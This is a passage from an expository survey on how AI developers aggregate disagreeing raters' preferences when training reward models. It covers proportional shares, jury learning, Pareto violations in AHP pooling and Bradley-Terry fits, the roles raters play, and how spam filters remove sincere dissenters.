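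Each group's favourite is guaranteed to appear at least as often as the group's share divided by the sum of the upper bounds, which in this example is 69% of the share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method limited to such comparisons can always do well. With 20 possible replies, none can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its share in every population.

They also limit what a group can gain by lying about its preferences. A group of two in nine cannot push its favourite above 61% of replies, and it gains nothing by lying when there are only two replies.

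A proportional method cannot always give the reply that a majority prefers to each alternative. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's recommendations won 78% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, while the proportional method's won 60%. But the proportional method recommended every group's favourite at least about half as often as the group's share warranted, whereas RLHF never recommended some groups' favourites. The proportional method did much worse in a language model trained to answer questions about favourite colours. The worst-served group got only about 9% of its share, though standard training gave it even less.

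In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) introduced small sets of weighted reward models that reproduce the raters' split on each pair of replies. A set is calibrated if, for any two replies, the models that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. On the panel, a model that rewards safety would have a weight of 7/9 and one that rewards privacy 2/9.

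The method adds one reward model at a time. Each new model is trained mainly on the pairs where the existing set is furthest from the raters' votes, and then the method recalculates all the weights. The developer needs several votes on each pair, which many datasets lack, but doesn't need to know who cast each vote or which groups the raters belong to. On four datasets with enough votes, sets of two to four models matched the votes better than any single model could, even one that always matched the majority vote.

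Calibration preserves the amount of dissent on each question, but it doesn't recover each dissenter's full set of views, because different mixtures of views can produce the same splits. A reward model in the set might agree with the privacy dissenters on one prompt and with different dissenters on the next, even if no rater holds both views. Matching the split on every pair of replies also doesn't guarantee that the right share of models will rank a given reply first among ten.

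### Juries chosen by the operator

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues built to classify online comments as toxic or acceptable, lets the people who develop or run a system decide whose judgments count. They specify who fills a jury's 12 seats, for example four women, or six conservatives and six liberals. A model predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge a new comment. The system then draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

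Guaranteeing minorities a floor or a share requires data on each rater's identity and characteristics, and the operator has to name the groups. The developers of one such system trained it on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people. Sixteen moderators of online communities designed juries that the researchers could analyse. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the dataset would have supplied. They reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the raters more than usual.

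A seat on the jury doesn't guarantee a say in the outcome. If the jurors' values for the two replies to the parent are averaged, the safety-first reply wins every time when four of the 12 jurors dissent, and the privacy-first reply wins every time when five do. The operator therefore decides the result by choosing the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it.

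### What the guarantees can cost

Maximin gives a group the same weight whatever its size. Two dissenters among nine thousand people would still get half the replies. It also favors groups that are hard to please. Suppose the dissenters valued the privacy-first reply at 0.20 and the safety-first reply at zero. Maximin would then choose the privacy-first reply every time, lowering each majority member from 0.75 to 0.25 to raise each dissenter from zero to 0.20. A small group could therefore set the result for everyone by holding extreme views, or by pretending to be less satisfied than it is.

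A developer can avoid much of this by setting a modest floor and maximising the total subject to it. With the original values, guaranteeing everyone at least 0.25 allows 81% of replies to put safety first. The seven then receive 0.66 each, and the total is 5.09, higher than under Nash welfare. Someone has to choose the floor's level, but the public can at least debate it.

Another protection is to limit which views are eligible for a guarantee. Few people think that a chatbot should help parents hurt their children in 1% of conversations because 1% of raters approve. A rule against serious harm can exclude such replies before anyone counts votes. Automatic limits are riskier, because a test for extremism that measures distance from the majority can exclude the minorities the guarantee is meant to protect. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove reward models that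 disagree with the population unusually often without losing too much calibration. On the panel, the safety model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater two times in nine, and the privacy model seven times in nine. If the developer removes every model that disagrees more than three times as often as the best one, the privacy model is removed and the dissenters lose their whole share. A cutoff of four times would keep it.

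Proportional shares have a different drawback, because they give some users a reply that most people reject. If parents have the same mix of views as the panel, the chatbot gives them the reply they prefer 65% of the time. Always putting safety first would do so 78% of the time. The dissenters get their share of the replies, but many of those replies go to parents who wanted the other one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues themselves doubt that a chatbot should mirror the population on highly contested issues, where they think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer.

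If each parent could choose whether to put privacy or safety first, those who agree with the seven would get 0.75 and those who agree with the two would get 0.90. The average would be 0.78, well above what any fixed mixture of replies achieves. But choice works best when a reply affects only the person who asked for it, and here it also affects the teenager, who is not part of the conversation. Halpern and colleagues add in their survey that adapting to each user can reinforce existing views and narrow the information a person sees, and they cite calls to limit such adaptation.

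Rules that rely on named groups also assume that people in the same group want roughly the same thing, but the jury-learning tests suggest otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 4, predictions that ignored who was rating were off by 0.90 on average. Adding the rater's demographic groups reduced the error only to 0.81, while also adding the rater's own record reduced it to 0.61. Giving women four seats therefore doesn't secure any particular view. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and check a population, not to guess its members' views. Narrower groups help less than one might expect, because they soon have too few members. One group in the jury-learning tests, conservative Hispanic men, had only 54 raters.

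Grouping people by their answers, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids stereotyping them but makes the guarantee harder for outsiders to check. A religious minority can't tell from a list of anonymous clusters whether the chatbot treats it fairly, so a developer may still need demographic labels for auditing even if the training doesn't use them.

Some decisions allow only one answer. A moderator, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. If the chatbot had to give every parent the same one of the two replies, maximin would choose privacy first, because the worst-off raters would receive 0.25 instead of 0.10, and two people would overrule seven. Nash welfare and the largest sum would both choose safety first, which would again leave the two dissenters without the reply they preferred.

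A better third option can sometimes resolve the conflict. If every rater valued a suggestion to talk with the teenager at 0.60, the total would be 5.40, almost as high as the 5.45 from always putting safety first, and no rater would receive less than 0.60. This is a good reason to look for new replies before debating how to divide the existing ones.

When no compromise reply exists, people can still compromise across several issues. For example, the developer might have to set one policy on reading a teenager's messages and another on tracking the teenager's phone. The seven want safety first on both, but tracking makes up 70% of what they care about. The two want privacy first on both, but messages make up 80% of what they care about. If the majority decides both policies, the seven get everything and the two get nothing. If the chatbot protects the messages and allows the tracking, the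 seven get 70% of what they want and the two get 80%. Tossing a coin for each policy would give both sides only 50% on average. To find this trade, the developer must know how much each person cares about one issue compared with the other.

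## Must the result respect what every rater agrees on?

If all raters prefer one reply to another, they don't need a rule for dividing the outcome, and the combined result should presumably rank the preferred reply higher. The Pareto principle requires this. But pooling judgments can violate the principle, and so can the reward models that developers fit to pooled choices.

### How pooling can overrule everyone

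In *Group-Preference Aggregation Methods Employed in AHP*, Ramanathan and Ganesh (1994) showed that pooling with the geometric mean can reverse a preference that every rater shares. Their example has five criteria and three options. Forman and Peniwati found a simpler example with three raters, two options (A1 and A2) and three equally important criteria.

On the first criterion, Raters 1 and 2 consider A2 twice as good as A1, but Rater 3 considers A1 to be 99 times as good as A2. On the second, Raters 1 and 3 consider A2 twice as good, but Rater 2 considers A1 to be 99 times as good. On the third, all three consider A2 nine times as good. The table shows A1's share under each criterion and its overall priority, the average of the three shares.

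| | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Rater 2 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Rater 3 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Pooled judgments | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Every rater prefers A2, but pooling their judgments puts A1 ahead. If we instead average the final priorities calculated for each rater, A1 scores 0.40 with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, so A2 wins.

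The reversal happens because an extreme ratio has more influence on the pooled judgments than on a rater's own priorities. A ratio of 99 to 1 gives A1 a share of 0.99, only slightly more than the 0.90 from a ratio of 9 to 1. But by answering 99 instead of 1/2, Rater 3 multiplies the pooled ratio on the first criterion by almost six, which puts A1 ahead for the whole group. Rater 2 does the same on the second criterion. The pooled judgments therefore favor A1 on two of the three criteria, although no single rater does.

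Forman and Peniwati went beyond Saaty's usual limit of 9 to make the effect easy to see. With 9 in place of 99, pooling would give A1 only 0.41. But smaller ratios are enough to reverse a preference that every rater shares if the raters also weight the criteria differently. Take the two raters with opposite values who compared a talk with the teenager and a refusal to help. Suppose each now thinks the refusal serves their less important aim five times as well as the talk does, instead of four times. Both still prefer the talk, by 0.74 to 0.26, but the pooled judgments favour the refusal, by 0.53 to 0.47.

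Ramanathan and Ganesh concluded that groups should combine their members' finished priorities with a weighted arithmetic mean. The mean met all their conditions except the one that irrelevant options should not affect the result. It also fails that condition in von Solms's example of two judges with opposite views.

Forman and Peniwati reply that the Pareto principle is irrelevant to a group that acts as one. This is a good reply if the extreme judgments reflect knowledge. Suppose A1 and A2 are candidates for a job. Rater 3 has discovered that A2 has almost no relevant experience, and Rater 2 has read A2's terrible references. Each discovery affects only one criterion, so both raters still narrowly prefer A2. A committee that combines the two discoveries should choose A1. But if a ratio of 99 only expresses how strongly a rater feels, the others learn nothing about the candidates from it,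 and the group ends up with an option none of its members wanted.

### Adding or multiplying across criteria

Another reply is that the raters never agreed. The original AHP takes a geometric mean across raters but adds up weighted shares across criteria, so the result can depend on which step the analyst does first. *Power Relations and Group Aggregation in the Multiplicative AHP and SMART* (Barzilai and Lootsma, 1994) uses geometric means for both steps, so the order doesn't affect the result.

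Van den Honert and Lootsma (1997), in *Group preference aggregation in the multiplicative AHP*, blamed the Pareto violation on the way the AHP represents a group's decision. They proposed a geometric mean procedure that satisfies all the suggested conditions. Under this procedure, Rater 1's ratio of A1 to A2 in the example is the cube root of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/9, or 0.30. The ratio for each of the other two raters is the cube root of 1/2 × 99 × 1/9, or 1.77. Two of the three raters now prefer A1, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. The group's ratio is 0.98, so A2 wins very narrowly.

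The two formulas therefore imply different overall preferences for Raters 2 and 3. An analyst who uses either formula is inferring those preferences from answers about single criteria, and could settle the question by asking the raters directly.

Decision analysts have argued about the two formulas since the 1980s. According to Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan (2009), in *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative*, critics of adding objected that introducing a copy of one option can change the ranking of the others. Saaty replied that new information may legitimately change a ranking. Krejčí and Stoklasa (2018), in *Aggregation in the analytic hierarchy process*, object that the result of adding depends on how the analyst scales the scores. A1's priority for Raters 2 and 3 falls from 0.47 to 0.44 if the analyst gives the better option under each criterion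 a score of 1 instead of making the two scores sum to 1.

Luis Vargas defended adding with an example in which no other method recovers the exact weights of some objects. Adding is clearly right when the criteria are parts of a total. Suppose one suitcase holds 9 kg of clothes and 1 kg of books, and another holds 1 kg of clothes and 3 kg of books. The first weighs 2.5 times as much. Adding each suitcase's shares of the clothes and books, weighted by the total amounts of each, gives 2.5, while multiplying gives 3.5. Privacy and safety have no common unit like the kilogram, so examples about weight don't show which formula suits them.

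Whether scores are added or multiplied also affects how often a compromise wins. Ishizaka and colleagues imagined a company choosing between a good engineer, a good salesperson and someone who is fairly good at both. They tested seven scales for turning verbal judgments into numbers. On two of them, adding never selected the all-rounder, and multiplying rarely did. Multiplying with a logarithmic scale selected the all-rounder most often.

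However, multiplying doesn't prevent Pareto violations when raters weight the criteria differently. Barzilai and Lootsma assume that the group has already agreed on those weights, but the two raters comparing the talk with the refusal have not. With multiplication, each prefers the talk by about three to one, but pooling their weights and judgments still favours the refusal, by 1.12 to 1. An AI developer's raters usually have different values, so Ramanathan and Ganesh's objection to pooling still holds there.

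Combining finished priorities avoids the problem only within a single decision. Chwolka and Raith (2001) show that group procedures in the AHP generally miss Pareto-optimal agreements when a group decides several issues. Suppose three raters set separate policies on reading a teenager's messages, tracking the phone and checking the browsing history. For each rater, a different policy makes up 60% of what they care about, and the other two raters disagree with them on it. The other two policies make up 20% each, and the rater is in the majority on both. If the group combines the raters' priorities policy by policy and everyone feels equally strongly within each policy, the majority wins all three decisions and each rater gets 40% of what they want. Reversing all three decisions would give each rater 60%. AI developers set many defaults separately, so they could easily miss such an agreement.

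### When a group's reasons contradict its conclusion

The same conflict can occur without any ratios or averages. Suppose a chatbot should help a parent read a teenager's messages if and only if the teenager is in serious danger, reading the messages would reduce the danger, and no less intrusive step would work. Each of three raters doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so all three conclude that the chatbot should refuse. But each condition wins two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions separately concludes that the chatbot should help.

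Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit named it the discursive dilemma. In its usual form, the majority's conclusion conflicts with the majority's reasons. In 2002, Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected, no rule can guarantee consistent group answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. The economist Klaus Nehring later showed that, apart from special cases, a group that derives its decisions from its joint view of the reasons cannot also guarantee that it will adopt any conclusion all its members reach, as the Pareto principle requires.

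When a group pools its judgments in the AHP, it settles its reasons, the criteria, before it reaches a decision. Pettit defends this order by arguing that a group that has to explain its decisions needs reasons that fit them. His argument resembles Forman and Peniwati's idea of the group as a new individual.

Voting on the conditions can also be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each of the three raters is right about each condition 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If all three conditions are true, the group reaches the right decision 72% of the time when it votes on the conditions, compared with 52% when it votes on the conclusion. But if exactly one condition is false, the group wrongly decides to help 8.3% of the time when it votes on the conditions, compared with 4.5% when it votes on the conclusion.

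These figures depend on each condition being a question of fact. Whether the teenager is in danger is one, but how much danger would justify the intrusion is a question of value. If the three raters differ only in their values, voting on the reasons doesn't make the group more accurate, and it produces a result that all three reject.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Sometimes a unanimous preference deserves little weight. The two raters who prefer the talk to the refusal agree on almost nothing else. The first wants the talk because she cares about privacy and thinks the talk protects it. The second wants it because he cares about safety and thinks the talk improves that. Each thinks the talk is bad for what the other cares about.

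The two raters agree only because at least one of them is wrong about what the talk would do. If the first rater is right, the talk is good for privacy and bad for safety, so the second should prefer the refusal, by 0.77 to 0.23. If the second is right, the first should prefer the refusal by the same margin. If the truth lies at the geometric mean of their judgments, both should prefer the refusal, by 0.53 to 0.47, as in the pooled result.

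The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people reach the same preference because their differences in belief and value happen to cancel out. He argued that the Pareto principle loses much of its force in these cases. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. An observer who wants the best for both has no reason to approve. The three economists proposed applying the Pareto principle only to choices where people agree about the relevant probabilities.

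An AHP group could follow a similar policy by pooling its judgments about what each reply would do while keeping each rater's own weights for privacy and safety. The group then recomputes each rater's priorities from the pooled estimates and combines them. In the example, both raters' priority for the talk becomes 0.47, so the group chooses the refusal, and both would agree with that choice if they accepted the pooled estimates.

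They might not accept them, though. The second rater could have good grounds for thinking that a talk would improve safety, and a developer who overrules him because of what he "should" prefer is being paternalistic. It can also be hard to separate facts from values. A judgment that the talk serves privacy four times as well as the refusal combines a prediction about what the parent will do next with a view of what counts as a loss of privacy.

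In standard chatbot training, the problem is harder to detect because raters only pick a reply. A developer who sees nine votes for the talk can't tell whether all nine raters had the same reason or two camps had opposite reasons. Asking raters to write down their criteria, as the CoVal project did, provides some of this information.

### How a reward model can reverse a unanimous choice

If a reward model could give every reply its own independent score, fitting it to complete comparisons would satisfy the Pareto principle, because a reply that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model uses the same parameters to score every reply, so raising one reply's score changes the scores of others.

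Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest model of this kind, which scores each reply by a weighted sum of its features. Each rater also ranks replies by a weighted sum, but with their own weights. The researchers proved that fitting one set of weights to all the raters' comparisons can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second. The result covers the Bradley-Terry model and most other standard ways of measuring fit. More data would not help, because the proof assumes that the developer already has every rater's complete ranking.

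Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the cause using an example with only one rater. Suppose the features are helpfulness and respect for privacy, and the rater weights them 0.5 and 1. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry model with two weights whose squares must sum to 1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Privacy | Rater's own score | Fitted score |
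|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the fitted model ranks B above C because it gives helpfulness a weight of almost 1 and privacy a weight of 0.06. The fit minimises a penalty, ln(1 + e^−gap), summed over the three comparisons, where the gap is the preferred reply's score minus the other's. Compared with the rater's own weights, scaled to the same size, the fitted weights increase the penalty for the comparison between B and C by 0.07. But they also widen A's lead over both other replies, which reduces the total penalty by 0.40.

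According to Halpern and colleagues, each comparison requires both the right order and a wide gap, and all the gaps depend on the same parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Comparisons that point in a common direction, or between replies that differ greatly, have more influence on how training allocates it. B and C differ only slightly, so training gains little by ranking them correctly.

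Without a limit, training could make the rater's own weights a thousand times as large, which would put every comparison in the right order with a wide gap. With several raters, disagreement keeps the weights moderate. When a panel splits seven to two, the best gap is about 1.25, and the average penalty is 0.53. At a gap of 5, the average penalty rises to 1.12 because the two dissenting votes add much larger penalties.

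Nine raters and four replies are enough to show the whole effect. The features are now how much a reply helps the parent monitor the teenager and how much safety advice it contains. Seven raters give monitoring a weight of 1 and safety advice a weight of 3. The two dissenters object to monitoring, so they give it a weight of −1 and safety advice a weight of 0.

| Reply | Monitoring | Safety advice | Score for each of the seven | Score for each of the two | Fitted score |
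|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 1.60 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.97 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.009 |

All nine raters prefer D to C, the seven because it gives more advice and the two because it involves less monitoring. But the best Bradley-Terry fit gives monitoring a weight of 0.63 and advice 0.34, which puts C above D. A majority of raters agrees with the seven's ranking (A, B, D, C) on every pair, and some set of weights could produce that ranking, but the fitted model doesn't.

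Combining the raters at a later stage would prevent this. If the developer knew each rater's scores and averaged them, D would beat C, because the average of nine positive differences is always positive. For the same reason, priority-level aggregation gave the unanimous choice in Forman and Peniwati's example.

Using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the networks' parameters have a suitable upper limit. Three raters are enough in both cases. The examples need more replies as the model becomes more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type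 of network behind chatbots.

These theorems prove that violations can occur, but not how often. The proofs use carefully placed replies, and the reversed pair is always nearly identical. A developer might not care much if a reward model ranks C and D in the wrong order, since they differ by a sentence. It would matter more if training on many comparisons about helpfulness made the model insensitive to privacy in general, because it could then also misrank replies that differ greatly in privacy.

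### Changing the data or the rule

Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the comparisons. Each comparison has a direction and a length, given by the difference between the two replies' features. They prove that a linear reward model satisfies the Pareto principle if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all have the same length, and at least two raters have different weights. The guarantee extends to pairs of replies that no rater has seen.

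The proof is mostly geometry. With data this even and the overall size of the weights fixed, the model fits each rater's comparisons better the closer its weights are in direction to that rater's own. Suppose the fitted weights wrongly rank a pair that all raters agree on. Turning them towards the direction that all raters prefer brings them closer to every rater's weights, which improves the fit for everyone, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

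Hollender and Kraiczy show that even coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary. Equal lengths are also not enough without even coverage. In the example with one rater, scaling the three differences to the same length leaves B and C almost tied, because two of the three comparisons are still mainly about helpfulness. Counting the comparison between B and C twice then puts C clearly ahead.

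A developer can rescale the lengths during training, but may have to collect more comparisons to cover neglected directions. Real replies may not exist in every direction, since some combinations of features never occur. Hollender and Kraiczy also leave open what it would mean to cover a language model's feature space evenly, because that depends on how the model represents text.

Ge and colleagues change the rule instead. They first considered rules that use only which reply the majority prefers in each pair. Such a rule can reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the model can express it, but they proved that every such rule violates the Pareto principle in some cases. When the model can't express the majority's ranking, it has to get some pairs wrong, and these rules treat a nine-to-nothing vote the same as a five-to-four vote. Developers who reduce each pair to a majority label discard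 the vote margins they would need to avoid overriding unanimous preferences.

The rule that Ge and colleagues propose keeps the unanimous pairs as requirements. To fill first place, it goes through the replies in order, starting with the one that beats the most others by a majority, and takes the first that some set of weights can put on top without breaking a requirement. It fills the remaining places in the same way. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of inequalities, can check each step quickly. The rule also guarantees that a reply that most raters rank first comes first, and that a winning reply never loses because somebody ranks it higher.

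The drawback is that developers must know which pairs every rater ranks the same way, and typical datasets contain only a few judgments of each pair. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this agreement from a sample, or predicting each rater's full ranking from the comparisons they made. They present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it trains better chatbots.

### What the principle gives dissenters

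On the panel of nine, Ge and colleagues' rule ranks the replies A, B, D, C. This corrects the mistake about C and D and exactly matches the ranking of the seven. The two dissenters rank the replies D, C, B, A, so the result reverses their preference on every pair except C and D, where everybody agreed. The rule fully satisfies the Pareto principle but still ranks the dissenters' least favorite reply first.

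The principle protects dissenters from a result that is worse for everyone. In the example with three policies, it would rule out the outcome that gave each rater 40% when 60% was available. But it can't protect them when raters disagree about which option is better, because somebody then prefers the other option.

Large panels are rarely unanimous. If each rater independently has a 95% chance of preferring the better reply, nine raters all agree 63% of the time and a hundred raters 0.6% of the time. For this reason, Hollender and Kraiczy think the principle of respecting unanimous preferences matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If one reply is better than another on all three, a reward model should score it higher. Halpern and colleagues defend the principle for human raters too, as a minimum requirement. Every standard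 voting rule satisfies it, and a method that violates it ignores the strongest agreement that raters can express.

Developers can use unanimous agreement as an easy test of a reward model. They can collect the pairs on which all raters agreed and count how many the model ranks the other way. A high count would suggest that the model neglects some feature raters care about. Developers couldn't tell from a low count how the model handles pairs on which raters split seven to two.

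## Are dissenting raters mistaken, or do they hold different values?

When a panel splits seven to two, the two dissenters may have clicked without reading, misunderstood the facts, or cared more about privacy than the others did. The vote looks the same in each case, but a developer should discard careless answers and correct factual errors, while raters with different values have a claim to be represented.

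### What raters are for

Whether a dissenter can be mistaken depends on what the developer wants raters to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the second, raters provide evidence, either about a fact, such as a safe drug dose, or about public opinion, such as whether most people find a word offensive. In the third, raters have authority. Their judgments count because the raters represent the public, and Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature".

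A rater whose role is to extend the designers' judgment is wrong whenever they disagree with her, and they can overrule her. A rater whose role is to give evidence about a drug dose is wrong if she calls an unsafe dose safe. A rater who acts as a representative and puts privacy first isn't wrong in either sense, as long as her view is reasonable. Coyne argues that developers should therefore choose and check raters differently for each role.

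| Role | Whom to choose | How to check answers | How to treat a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' answers, or with other raters' | A majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Compare with other raters' answers | A majority label is usually enough |
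| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Don't test for agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't test for agreement | Depends on what is fair |

Weighting raters by expertise makes sense when they provide evidence about facts, such as a pharmacist's view of a dose. But if the raters represent the public, giving the pharmacist extra weight makes the panel less representative, and there is no independent right answer that the extra weight could help it reach. A developer may still need to weight raters to correct the make-up of a panel meant to be representative. If a third of users are over 60 but only a ninth of the raters are, the older raters should count for more, regardless of how well they judge.

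Coyne considers some mixtures of these roles incoherent. A developer can't defer to representatives of the public while dropping the ones who disagree with the company. Extending the designers' judgment also conflicts with gathering evidence, unless the designers want to follow the facts or public opinion. Evidence and authority fit together better. Coyne cites Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. But courts keep the two roles separate by calling a doctor as a witness rather than giving a juror with medical training two votes.

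Developers often leave it unclear whether raters should apply their own values or the company's. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project, the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Yet they told raters to ensure that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vague instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. One rater may report what she thinks the company wants while another reports what he believes, so they can disagree even if they share the same values and neither has made a mistake. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its raters as independent while still controlling the result, and so appear to shift responsibility for its model's harms.

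Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of question. Designers can settle matters of style, experts can check facts, a sample of the public can show what people find offensive, and representatives should decide how a chatbot handles political controversy. The parent's request raises a factual question about whether reading the messages would reduce the danger. It also raises the question of how much danger would justify the intrusion, on which reasonable people persistently disagree. Coyne would leave that second question to the designers or to representatives. Someone who believes in moral facts could treat it as a matter of evidence too, but would then need a way to recognise moral experts.

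Treating raters as representatives does not by itself protect dissenters. Coyne notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and the panel's two dissenters lose under that rule whenever privacy conflicts with safety.

### What spam filters remove

An answer from someone who didn't read the question is worthless, so developers try to remove spammers. Many identify them by unusual patterns of answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what else this method removes. They needed datasets that still included the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable.

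The first was DICES-350, in which 123 people rated the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its makers had marked 19 of these raters as spammers. The second was a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work. Its makers had marked 40 of the workers as spammers.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three measures of reliability and removed the lowest scorers. The first was MACE's competence score, which estimates how often a rater gives a true answer instead of spamming. The second was CrowdTruth, which scores raters by how closely they match other raters and the combined answer, with smaller penalties on ambiguous items. The third was a rater's average Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond chance.

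Most raters in both datasets were sincere, so removing nobody would classify 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the survey raters correctly. No filter did better than that on the survey. On DICES, MACE and Cohen's kappa did better than removing nobody if they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and worked best at 2–4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. Every filter moved the average rating away from the sincere raters' average once it had removed more than about 5% of raters. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers.

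The filters failed partly because they rest on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the marked spammers answered in patterns much like those of sincere raters, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. When Fleisig and colleagues tested the filters on artificial spammers, all three methods did well at finding those who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa failed on both datasets. MACE found them all on DICES but did worse than no filter on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer.

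Filtering out the raters who agree least with the others hurts dissenters. Suppose 100 people judge prompts that all set privacy against safety. Fifteen are spammers who always click the safety reply without reading. Of the other 85, 66 sincerely prefer safety and 19 sincerely prefer privacy, so 22% of the sincere raters are dissenters. If everyone's vote counts equally, the privacy reply gets 19% of the votes, slightly less than that 22%. A filter that drops the 15 people who agree least with the others would drop 15 dissenters and keep every spammer. The privacy reply would then have four votes out of 85, or 5%.

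Even if the 15 spammers clicked at random, this filter would drop the dissenters first, because random clickers side with the majority half the time and the dissenters never do. The filter would work better on a wider range of prompts. If only one prompt in five set privacy against safety and all sincere raters agreed on the rest, the dissenters would side with the majority 80% of the time. Developers should therefore use questions on which sincere people agree to find spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding test questions with known answers and using information such as how long a rater spends on each task.

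This evidence comes from only two datasets, whose makers inferred who the spammers were from their answers, attention checks and other information. If those checks looked for repeated answers, that would help explain why the spammers who stood out were repetitive. The main danger is the same whoever the spammers are, because any filter based on agreement will give low scores to people who often disagree.

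### What equal weights let in

Keeping every rater and weighting their answers equally also has a drawback, because it mixes noise with people's values if some answers don't reflect any view. The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that this happens, but their evidence needs a closer look before a developer removes any raters.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater may have liked one reply better.

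The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the AI model were the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them, all of which involved greetings, similar small talk or simple facts. None of the four cases about contested values was among the 25. In one of those four, a chatbot gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored it 87 once and 54 another time. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. The researchers considered the type of content when they classified the cases, which partly explains the pattern. Even so, these cases don't show that people's answers about values reflect no real preference.

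Two of their best-known figures come from PluriHarms: the 18.6% of majority verdicts that changed without the most inconsistent raters, and the 13-point gap in harm ratings between the more and less consistent halves. Both rely on a different measure, which doesn't compare repeated answers at all. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it is:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random

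The idea is that someone with a settled view of a theme should give its prompts similar scores, but prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One prompt in PluriHarms asks how a school records grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A rater who scores these 10 and 80 adds more variance than one who scores both 80, but may have thought harder about the difference. This could also help explain the 13-point gap, if the raters who seem inconsistent are the ones who notice when a prompt on an alarming theme is harmless.

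Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated five-rater panels, comparing the majority verdicts of panels drawn from the more consistent and less consistent halves of raters with those of panels drawn from all raters. The verdict changed on 17 prompts for the more consistent half and on 11 for the less consistent half. Some verdicts will therefore probably change whichever half a developer keeps. Drawing panels from a random half would show how many of these changes are due to chance.

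The reworded requests are better evidence that some answers are unreliable. Two prompts in PluriHarms are differently worded requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power while bypassing its safety systems. One had an average harm score of 80 and the other 65, and 24% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. It is hard to think of a value that would justify scoring them so differently. But the analysis covers only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

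Weighting raters equally counts answers with little or no view behind them, while filtering by agreement removes sincere dissenters. Filtering by consistency avoids comparing people with the majority, but it can still remove a view. In PluriHarms, it would shift the result towards stricter raters. Personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the filter would probably not remove any demographic group, but it might remove a permissive view held across many groups.

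### Asking the same question twice

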